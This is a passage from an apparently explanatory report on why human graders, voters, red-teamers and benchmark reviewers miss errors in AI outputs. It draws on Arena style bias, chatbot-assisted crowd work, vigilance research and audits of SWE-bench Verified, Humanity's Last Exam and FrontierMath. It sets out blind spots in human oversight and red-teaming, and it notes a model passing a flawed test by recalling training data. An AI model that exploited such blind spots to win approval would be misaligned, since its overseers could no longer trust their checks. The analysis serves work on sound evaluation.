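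Low agreement is better evidence of poor work when the question has a right answer. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found near-random agreement among crowd workers who labelled texts as consistent or inconsistent, and concluded that their labels were relatively poor. Even then, a grader who disagrees with the others may be right. When annotators in the project revised their labels, 69% of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", in cases where one annotator had found an inconsistency that the other had missed. A developer who dismissed graders for disagreeing could lose the ones who find errors.

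A grader's average agreement with others can also hide where she differs from them. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that much of the variation in labels comes from how particular people respond to particular items, rather than from people's backgrounds or the items alone. High agreement doesn't show that the graders are right, since they may all have made the same mistake.

### Careless votes on public sites

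Visitors to ChatbotArena vote without pay, and an unknown share of their votes may be random. To see how much this would matter, Zhao and colleagues replaced some of 55,000 real votes on 64 models with random ones. With 10% random votes, one of the three models they tracked rose five places, another fell five, and the third stayed where it was.

We would expect noise to cause shifts in opposite directions, and more votes should make those shifts smaller. But a ranking can be fragile even without careless voters if the models have similar scores. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025), removing 0.003% of votes can change the top rankings.

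A single careless vote is hard to detect because it looks like an honest vote by someone with different tastes. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with other people's, since people who disagree about individual answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This requires many votes from each person, but on the voting site described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), about 60% of users made three comparisons or fewer.

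ChatbotArena (later LMArena, now Arena) has tried to remove such votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 it began to exclude users with statistically unusual voting patterns because it considered their votes arbitrary. The filter should reduce noise, but it can't remove a preference that most voters share.

### Estimating what voters reward

Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength $\beta$ and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference in strength:

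$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that ran the site at the time, adds a term for each feature of style:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big).$$

Here $z_k$ describes how much more of feature $k$ answer A has than answer B. For length, LMSYS divides the difference in tokens by the total, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. It then normalises the features to make them comparable. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly the feature predicts a win. LMSYS fits $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the votes together.

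In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. The table compares the two sets of coefficients.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | – | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.029 |
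| Positive tone | – | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | – | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.003 |

Length matters far more than the other features. If the normalised features are in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than a rival answer from an equally strong model wins about 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more headers wins only about 51% of the time.

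The adjustment still changed the rankings considerably. In the 2024 analysis, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. In 2025, when the adjustment also covered tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena still adjusts for style, according to its *FAQ*, and in May 2026 it added two terms to the model for votes that it collects during ordinary chats. One corrects for voters' tendency to choose the answer on the left. The other corrects for an advantage that models have when a model from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

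### Is a preference for style a mistake?

Voters who prefer longer answers may be making a mistake, or they may want the extra detail. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and someone who is upset may reasonably prefer a kind reply. Preferences also depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects for search queries, and stopped adjusting its search leaderboard for style by default while it investigated.

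Longer answers may also be better. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make it both longer and more accurate. The adjustment would then attribute some of the answer's quality to its length and underrate the model that wrote it. Lists seem to have been given credit for length in the same way. When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be longer.

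The adjustment can also miss real biases. It doesn't account for invented references or a confident tone, for instance, so if voters reward these, models that use them will still seem stronger. The votes also don't record which answers were correct. To find out whether length misleads people, researchers would need to know how often voters chose a longer wrong answer over a shorter right one.

Some effects are harder to defend as a matter of taste. Nobody has a good reason to prefer an answer because it is on the left, so that tendency probably comes from low effort or from giving the first answer too much weight. On Scale AI's site, users favoured answers that took longer to load, even after an adjustment for length and formatting. Scale AI suggests that people unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that some other difference between the answers could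 explain the result. Answers on the site also won only 20% of comparisons when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, compared with 67% when they were 2,000 tokens longer.

Training on even a reasonable preference can cause problems, because the model may learn the style without the substance. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training a model on people's preference scores makes its outputs disproportionately more assertive.

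### Pay, pace and job security

Raters' accounts suggest that they work in haste. In 2023, Bloomberg interviewed contractors who reviewed answers from Google's chatbot, Bard. According to Popular Science's summary of their complaints, *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, thousands of people reportedly worked at "breakneck speeds", some for as little as $14 an hour.

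Later disputes centred on GlobalLogic, a contractor whose workers rate answers from Google's Gemini. The Nation (2025) reported that workers there published a letter in April demanding fairer pay and more job security. GlobalLogic declined to comment. AFP reported that almost 250 people lost their jobs at the company that September, after several had complained about differences in pay. AFP also asked OpenAI about complaints in the industry, and OpenAI replied that it takes appropriate action over breaches of contract.

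The American union CWA published a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, along with 15 interviews. Of those surveyed, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities and 25% relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. SOMO, a research group that studies corporations, describes similar complaints about low wages and insecure work from data workers in Kenya.

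Workers with grievances may be more likely to talk to a journalist or answer a union's survey, so we can't tell from these accounts how common such conditions are. The accounts also don't measure how many errors the workers missed. But they do suggest how employers could cause low effort. A rater on a tight deadline can't check every claim, however conscientious she is. If she has waited hours for a task, she may accept one she isn't qualified for, and so lack knowledge as well as time. And if she fears losing her job for disagreeing with colleagues, she has a reason to guess their verdict instead of reporting her own.

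Better pay wouldn't necessarily solve these problems, since a higher hourly wage doesn't give a rater more time for each output.

### Graders who ask a chatbot

A grader who wants to save time can also have a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise texts. They used keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

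Newer estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

- **Admitted use.** Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users told researchers that they had used language models in some of their survey work, as Stanford GSB reports.
- **Suspicious text.** *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes studies in which up to 45% of submissions contained text that had evidently come from a language model, such as the remark "I don’t experience confusion in the same way humans do".
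- **Fully automated answers.** A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) found signs that chatbots had completed 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk, but little evidence of this on other platforms. Phelim Bradley, the chief executive of Prolific, cites what seems to be the same study and puts the rate at 1% or less outside Mechanical Turk. His company sells access to participants, so it has an interest in a low figure.

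Researchers may often fail to notice when crowd workers submit machine-generated answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), only 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing machine-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which may mean that the less experienced researchers had missed some.

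Most of these figures come from surveys and writing tasks, so we can't use them to estimate how many graders use chatbots. Grading may be harder to monitor than writing. Prolific's check for copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs works only for written answers. A grader can paste two outputs into a chatbot on her phone, then click on the one it recommends.

Copying a chatbot's verdicts turns low effort into a systematic error. Suppose five graders each miss 30% of errors, independently. A majority vote misses about 16%. Now suppose they all copy the verdicts of the same chatbot, which misses 20%. Each grader has become more accurate, but the majority vote misses 20% because they all miss the same errors. With fifteen graders, the majority would miss about 5% if they worked independently, but still 20% if they copied. The chatbot may also share blind spots with the model whose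 outputs they are grading, especially if the same company trained both.

Such graders could look excellent in a developer's records. They would agree with one another, and probably with their own earlier verdicts if the chatbot answered consistently. They might also pass the attention checks. When Bradley's team ran AI agents through its survey, the agents matched or beat the human average on nearly every measure of quality.

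*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) estimates that at least 27.5% of participants in a Mechanical Turk survey may have used a language model even though copying and pasting was disabled. Keystroke data was missing from 13.7% of responses, possibly because participants had tampered with the tracking software. The paper also warns that people who can't use a chatbot may simply submit poor answers. For a developer who combines many verdicts, careless answers could still be better than copied ones, since random errors tend to cancel out and copied errors don't.

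### Why these records can mislead

People choose where to work, so a difference between platforms may reflect who uses them. Mechanical Turk may attract more people who automate their work, or its jobs may be easier to automate. Low-paid raters may also differ from better-paid ones in their experience, their training and the tasks they receive.

Differences between tasks can even make extra effort look harmful. Suppose a second minute of checking raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on easy outputs and from 50% to 60% on hard ones. Graders spend one minute on 80 of 100 easy outputs and two minutes on the other 20. For 100 hard outputs, they spend one minute on 20 and two minutes on 80. Their one-minute verdicts are then right 82% of the time and their two-minute verdicts only 67%. A developer who looked only at these totals might tell graders to work faster, although the second minute improved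 accuracy on both kinds of output.

Assigning outputs to graders at random would make comparisons between graders fairer, but graders would still decide how hard to work on each output, so isolating the effect of effort requires an experiment. In *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered one with about 3,000 participants. It runs until the end of 2026 and tests whether technical barriers, moral appeals and penalties reduce the use of language models in online data work.

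## Why people searching for rare failures miss them

Wrong outputs are common in most grading experiments, but they are very rare when someone reviews a good model's everyday outputs for dangerous failures. If one output in 200 is dangerous and a reviewer reads 200 a day, she will see one a day on average, and none on 37% of days.

Red-teamers can also miss a failure because they decide what to ask the model and may never try a prompt that would trigger it.

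Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how people search for rare things, in experiments with radar displays, medical scans and pictures of luggage. None of these experiments used AI outputs, so they can only suggest what happens when people read a model's answers.

### How attention falls over a long watch

In the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for signs of German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a book chapter on the research that followed, they had extensive training and obvious reasons to do well, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in a series of experiments.

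Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test in which participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial one step a second and reported whenever it skipped a step. The pointer skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of its moves. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely.

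It is less clear whether participants could have kept up their performance by trying harder. Shalev reports that performance rose sharply after a telephone message an hour into the task encouraged participants to try harder. But *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect, and lists the telephone call among the interruptions that helped. The call both interrupted the task and encouraged effort, so the result doesn't show which of these improved performance. A comparison with a call that gave no encouragement would have helped separate the two.

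Researchers also disagree about what changes during a watch. People may report signals less readily (a stricter response criterion), become less able to tell signals from non-signals, or stop looking for a while (a lapse). The review describes a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, which found that the ability to tell them apart declined on average. Critics later pointed out that false alarms are often close to zero from the start and can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion can look like lost ability. A large recent experiment seemed to show lost ability, but when other researchers reanalysed it, they found evidence for lapses instead.

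People may also become stricter because they learn how rare the signals are. In 1978, Craig analysed 30 studies and found that observers tend to report too many signals at first, then bring their reports closer to the true number. A reviewer of AI outputs could make the same adjustment without being tired. But people in Mackworth's experiment recovered fully after a half-hour break, which shouldn't have made them forget how rare the signals were. This suggests that fatigue or lapses mattered too.

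### The effect of rarity

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), had people look for a tool in pictures of cluttered objects and varied how many of the pictures contained one. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, who knew how common the tools were and had been told not to answer "absent" automatically.

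Experts also miss rare targets. In a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, summarised in *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists read the same cancer cases in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a set where it was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal items, 30 of them extremely rare.

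| Search | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, Wolfe and colleagues' experiment | 7% (in half of the pictures) | 30% (in 1%) |
| Tools, Fleck and Mitroff's experiment | 10% (in half) | 31% (in 2%) |
| Cancers, read by specialists | 12% | 30% |
| Illegal items in a game | 8% (more than 1% of the time) | 73% (less than 0.15%) |

The specialists knew what cancer looks like, and the cases were the same both times, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they missed 18 more in every hundred. They may have read the test set more carefully for other reasons, such as knowing it was a test. The game's result is less certain because the rarest items were different objects from the others and may have been harder to spot.

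The evidence from radiology is also mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 study in which rarity had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease. However, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how strongly rarity affected them.

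Mitroff, one of the researchers behind the game, points out that cancer may appear in about one mammogram in a hundred, while any particular sign of it is ten times rarer. The game suggests a similar problem for AI safety. A model might fail fairly often in minor ways, so that a reviewer is used to raising objections, but produce one especially dangerous kind of output so rarely that she has stopped expecting it. The overall failure rate would hide this problem.

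### Stopping early or needing more evidence

According to a leading theory, searchers miss rare targets both because they give up sooner and because they need more evidence before they say that a target is there. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes this theory.

Fleck and Mitroff suspected a simpler cause, that people saw the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. They let half of their participants correct the previous answer. When 2% of pictures contained a tool, this group at first missed 27% of the tools, about as many as the other group, but only 10% after corrections. Most of their misses had been slips made while answering a picture every few seconds. Letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, so slips can't be the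 whole explanation. Slips should matter least for graders who spend minutes on each output, but someone clicking through hundreds of short answers might well benefit from an undo button.

Early stopping doesn't fully explain the misses either. Kunar and colleagues note that slowing people down did little to help in earlier experiments. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion changed by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, but found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. The true change in the criterion is probably smaller, since small studies tended to report the largest effects and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

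A stricter criterion is a sensible response to rarity if the aim is to be right as often as possible. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, and suppose that a missed error costs $K$ times as much as a false flag. In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the criterion that keeps the total cost lowest is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{pK}\right).$$

The attentive grader from the earlier examples has a $d'$ of 2.12. If missing an error is as bad as objecting to a correct output, her best criterion is zero when half of the outputs are wrong, and she catches 86% of the errors. When 1% are wrong, she should object only to the most suspicious outputs, and she catches 13% of the errors even though she reads just as closely.

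If missing an error is 99 times as bad as raising a false flag, the grader's best criterion at a 1% error rate goes back to zero, and she catches 86% of the errors again. She also flags 14% of the sound outputs, so in a batch of 1,000 she catches eight or nine of the ten errors and raises about 143 false flags. A developer who wants that result has to tell her so, and mustn't penalise her for the false flags.

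### Whether pay and feedback help

Accurate feedback can make people miss more rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more in studies where people were told after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing next time.

People who classify items one by one without feedback sometimes make the opposite error, and begin to count milder examples as clear ones become rare. A reviewer might therefore start reporting slightly rude answers as failures once the model has stopped giving very rude ones, and her reports would hide the improvement. Researchers have seen this effect mainly in classification tasks, and it does not reliably appear when people search a picture for a target.

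Kunar and colleagues tested false feedback on 60 people without medical training, who looked for cancers in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. After each block of images, the researchers told some participants that most people miss 20% of cancers but that they themselves were missing about 40%. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback and looked at healthy images for longer, but also raised more false alarms. When the researchers told another group that they were doing badly on both misses and false alarms, false alarms rose and misses did not clearly fall.

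The people who believed they were doing badly missed the fewest cancers, but they rated their own effort lowest, at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 among people given no feedback and 4.5 among people told they were doing well. Graders' ratings of their own effort may therefore reflect how well they think they did more than how hard they worked.

Appeals to conscience had mixed results. People who signed a pledge to do their best missed fewer targets when searching for a letter T among Ls, but not when searching mammograms. In another experiment, people who read an emotional passage about the importance of finding cancer missed fewer targets than those who read a neutral one, with no detectable increase in false alarms. Each group had only 20 people, and each person saw only 20 targets, so the differences between experiments could easily be due to chance.

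Paying people can help if the money rewards finding targets. Kunar and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewards for correct answers and penalties for misses reduced the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets paid more than common ones. When rarity and reward conflicted, rarity had the stronger influence.

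### Low effort or bias?

When targets are rare, it is hard to tell whether a miss comes from low effort or from bias. The radar observers and the mammographers were skilled and willing to work, but they missed more targets under conditions that encouraged them to expect none. Their errors leaned towards reporting nothing, which suggests bias. But searchers who give up sooner also put less effort into each picture, even if they haven't chosen to.

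Showing people the same item twice can partly separate the causes of missed failures. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of failures on each reading. She will miss only 4% both times if her misses are random, but the full 20% if she misses the same ones each time.

*Errors in visual search* suggests that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and that little except more time and attention will reduce such misses. When targets are harder to see, people are more likely to miss the same ones again. Drawing people's attention to faint targets reduced some of these repeated misses. If reading works the same way, a second look would often catch an open threat in a model's answer, but would help less with harmful advice written in the tone of a careful doctor.

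### Stopping after the first finding

Radiologists call missing a second abnormality after finding the first "satisfaction of search". Fleck and Mitroff list it among the causes that may explain radiologists' misses better than rarity does. The searcher may stop because she has found something, or she may keep looking with less attention because the first finding still takes up some of it.

Stopping after the first error does no harm if the grader only has to accept or reject the output, but it matters when developers use her comments to decide what to fix. She might report a wrong date and miss an invented medical study two paragraphs later. A red-teamer could likewise record a mild failure and move on just before finding a serious one.

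A researcher could measure how often finding one error makes graders miss another by giving all graders the same serious error and adding an obvious minor one earlier in half of the copies. If 70% of graders report the serious error when it appears alone and 50% do when it follows the minor one, the minor error caused an extra 20% of graders to miss it. A record of how far they scrolled would show whether they stopped reading or read on and missed it.

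### How far scans resemble AI outputs

The signals in Mackworth's experiments lasted only a moment, but a model's answer stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, as a mammogram does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses this difference between older research on attention and medical screening. Studies of screening are therefore the closer comparison, though screening still differs from reading. People can take in a picture of luggage in seconds, while a long answer may take ten minutes to read. People searching luggage for a hammer also know beforehand what one looks like, but a reviewer of AI outputs may be looking for a kind of failure that nobody has described.

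Rarity could matter less for text, because a person who has to follow an argument can't answer out of habit every few seconds. It could also matter more, because skimming is easier than reading every line. AISI's list of open research problems includes how to measure and reduce the errors people make when most of the material they see is sound.

The experiment would be simple. Two groups of graders would judge the same 20 bad outputs, mixed with 20 sound ones for the first group and 980 for the second. The time required may put researchers off, since at five minutes per output, each grader in the second group would need 83 hours. Until someone runs it, we can't assume that a grader who catches 80% of errors in a test full of them will do as well on a model that rarely makes any.

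### What a red team's results can hide

In an early and unusually large red-teaming effort at Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected and released 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). Models trained with RLHF became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. The harmful outputs ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical content that involved no violence.

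Red-teamers' success rate can fall because the model fails less often, because the remaining failures lie where nobody looked, or because those failures have become too subtle to notice. Counting attacks isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so gaps in the search and failures too subtle to notice each need a separate measure.

| Problem | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked there | No one tested the model in Portuguese | Share of planned areas tested, and overlap between separate teams' findings |
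| Someone saw the failure and didn't recognise it | A dangerous dose passes as sound advice | Share of known failures that red-teamers flag |
| People disagree whether it is a failure | One reviewer finds a joke cruel and another finds it harmless | Agreement beyond chance, once both have read the same passage closely |

The chance of finding a rare failure depends on how red-teamers spread their attempts. Suppose a team makes 10,000 attempts on a model with 100 areas of use, and one area contains a failure that appears in 1% of attempts there. If the team makes 100 attempts in every area, it has a 37% chance of never triggering the failure. If it instead makes 80% of its attempts in ten favourite areas, each of the other 90 gets only about 22. The chance of never triggering the failure then rises to 72%, assuming the failure is equally likely to be in any area.

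Red-teamers may keep finding the same kinds of failure because repeating a success is easy, particularly if they are paid for each one, or because they can't think of anything else to try. Assigning each red-teamer an area they have ignored helps to distinguish these two causes. A red-teamer who soon finds failures there was able to find them but hadn't looked. If they find none and a specialist then finds several, they probably lacked the knowledge.

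A developer can estimate how many failures remain by having two teams work separately. If the teams find $n_A$ and $n_B$ failures, and $m$ of these are the same, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_A\,n_B}{m}.$$

Biologists count fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same areas. Suppose a model has 100 failures, 40 of them in areas neither team thinks of. Each team finds 30 of the other 60, with 15 found by both. The formula gives 60 failures in total. The teams have found 45 between them, so the developer concludes that 15 remain, when the true number is 55.

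Recognition is easier to measure, because a developer can mix known failures (seeded errors) into transcripts and count how many of them red-teamers flag. The seeded errors have to be about as rare as real failures, because the searches for tools suggest that people may do far better when half of the transcripts are bad than they would at work. At a realistic failure rate of 1%, however, a test with 50 seeded errors would require 5,000 transcripts.

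Poor recognition also weakens any claim that a model is safe. If a red-teamer makes 300 independent attempts and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If she recognises only half of the failures she triggers, the rate could be as high as 2%.

Disagreement can look like poor recognition, since in both cases one person flags an output that another passes. To tell which it is, a developer can show the second person the passage that worried the first. If she says she overlooked it, the problem was recognition. If she still considers it harmless, the two disagree about what counts as a failure, and reading more carefully won't resolve that. Researchers still debate what should count, and *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) is about how to evaluate harmfulness in red-teaming.

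Simple percentages exaggerate agreement when failures are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 5% of transcripts at random will agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because both passed the transcript. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 transcripts and each flags 50 as failures, but only 25 are the same. Each reviewer has passed half of the transcripts the other flagged. Their kappa is only 0.47, even though they agree on 95% of the transcripts.

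## Audits that found errors earlier reviewers had passed

Developers rarely recheck the outputs that graders accept, so most misses stay hidden. An audit can uncover them and, if the original review was well documented, may also suggest why the reviewers went wrong. Three of the best-documented cases involve benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for testing AI models. Their reviewers checked test questions and answer keys, not AI outputs, so a miss means approving a faulty question. The comparison is still useful because both jobs require deciding whether technical material that looks right is correct. A fourth case, an update to ChatGPT, involves AI outputs.

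### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench measures how well models fix real bugs in open-source Python software. The model is given a bug report and the existing code, and its fix counts as correct only if it passes hidden tests. By 2024, OpenAI had noticed that some of these tests rejected working fixes, and its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the problems.

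The developers rated, from 0 to 3, how badly each bug report lacked necessary information and how likely the tests were to reject valid fixes. Three developers rated each problem separately, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them gave a 2 or 3 on either question. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. They also had time to learn each codebase, though OpenAI doesn't report their pay or how long they spent on each problem. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

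OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from this set that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any flaws they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description hadn't mentioned. The remaining seven had other flaws.

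OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and unfair tests make models fail, so the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. The true share may be higher, since a model can pass an unfair test if it saw the original fix during training. GPT-5.2, a later model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed it remembered the parameter from the software's history.

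Independent mistakes, rather than a shared blind spot, could explain why three developers passed each of the 82 flawed problems. Suppose all roughly 1,160 discarded problems were flawed, and about 90 flawed ones remained among the 540 that passed. About 7% of the flawed problems would then have gotten past all three developers, which is what we would expect if each developer independently missed 41% of them.

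OpenAI published the developers' individual ratings, so researchers could test this explanation. If the developers missed flaws independently at that rate, then for about 30% of the flawed problems, only one of the three would have objected. If they nearly always objected together, the flaws that got through were probably ones none of them could see. False flags would complicate the analysis because they also produce lone objections.

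OpenAI's examples suggest that more checking would have caught some of the flaws. One problem was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report never mentioned that name, so a working fix that used another name would fail. A developer could have noticed this by comparing the report with the tests. Another problem described one bug, but its tests covered three. That flaw takes longer to find because the developer has to work out what each test checks, but finding it doesn't seem to require rare expertise.

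The 2026 engineers were also better placed to find errors, because at least twice as many of them reviewed each problem and a strong model's repeated failures had already shown which problems were most likely to be flawed. They may also have been stricter, since the 2024 screening allowed problems with minor flaws, and the later engineers might have considered some of those flaws serious.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It then audited SWE-bench Pro too, using AI agents and human reviewers, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

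### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. Other experts reviewed the questions but spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answers fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

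The organisers had accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. This rule makes a benchmark harder, but it also favours questions with a wrong answer in the key, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and that models correctly answer 80% of the others. The filter would keep nearly all of the 50 faulty questions but only 190 of the 950 sound ones. Without any bias among the people involved, the share of faulty questions would rise from 5% to about 21%.

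Expert reviewers could have removed these questions, but a few minutes is rarely enough to find the relevant studies or repeat a calculation. The main cause therefore seems to be too little checking, for which the organisers were responsible because they set the rules. It is less clear how many errors the reviewers would have caught with an hour per question. Some may have lacked the specialised knowledge, and FutureHouse's experts had an AI agent to search the literature.

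An answer that contradicts published studies may still be right, because the studies can be wrong. The organisers' review of a health-related subset found that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, and with 25% under conditions closer to FutureHouse's.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Specialists typically need hours to solve one, and the hardest can take days. According to the announcement (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*), expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and checked that nobody could easily guess the answer. The announcement gives no details of the reviewers' pay, how long they had, or whether they solved the problems themselves.

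Epoch also had experts review a random sample a second time, and about one problem in 20 turned out to need correction. Its estimates of the error rate later changed a great deal:

| Date | Basis of the figure | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Second reviews of a random sample | About 5% |
| Original release | Epoch's estimate | 7% |
| October 2025 | Known errors not yet corrected | 2% |
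| October 2025 | Cautious assumption | 10% |
| May 2026 | Fatal errors flagged in an AI-assisted review | About a third |
| June 2026 | Problems corrected or removed | 42% |

The estimate from the original release and both October figures appear in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). The May figure comes from a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, in which Epoch promised a thorough human review before any corrections. In the end, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

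If 42% of the problems had errors from the start, the second reviewers in 2024 caught only about one error in eight. This estimate is rough because the benchmark changed after 2024 and Epoch may have counted smaller flaws in 2026. But even the fatal errors flagged in May were several times as common as the second reviews had suggested. The second reviewers may have missed the same errors as the first reviewers.

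Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A single slip in a long calculation can change the answer while leaving the argument convincing. A reviewer is more likely to find the slip by solving the problem from scratch than by reading the author's solution, which may lead them to make the same mistake. But solving each problem would take hours or days, so reviewers could have worked conscientiously and still missed many errors.

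Some reviewers may also have lacked the right knowledge. The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers said that the research-level problems he looked at were outside his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. However, Epoch corrected or removed a smaller share of the problems in the hardest tier (38%) than of the others (43%). If lack of knowledge were the main cause, we might expect the opposite, unless Epoch had chosen reviewers for the hardest tier more carefully.

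The auditors in 2026 had much better tools than the original reviewers. In 2024, no model that Epoch tested could solve more than 2% of the problems. By June 2026, the best model solved 87% of the corrected problems in the easier tiers and 88% in the hardest. A model that good can suggest an independent answer to compare with the answer key, so the fact that the audit found errors they missed doesn't show that the 2024 reviewers were careless.

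Auditors who use AI assistance may change an answer to match the models' answers, which raises the models' scores whether or not the change is right. All the models' scores rose after the corrections, although their ranking stayed similar. Fixing real errors would also raise scores, so only the human review can show that the new answers are correct.

The original errors had probably made the models look weaker than they were. In October 2025, Epoch reported that 57% of the problems in the easier tiers had been solved by at least one model. It assumed that 10% of the problems were faulty and estimated that another 20% were probably out of reach for current models. Since about 43% of the problems in those tiers later needed correction or removal, some of the apparent difficulty must have come from errors in the problems or their answers.

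### The GPT-4o update

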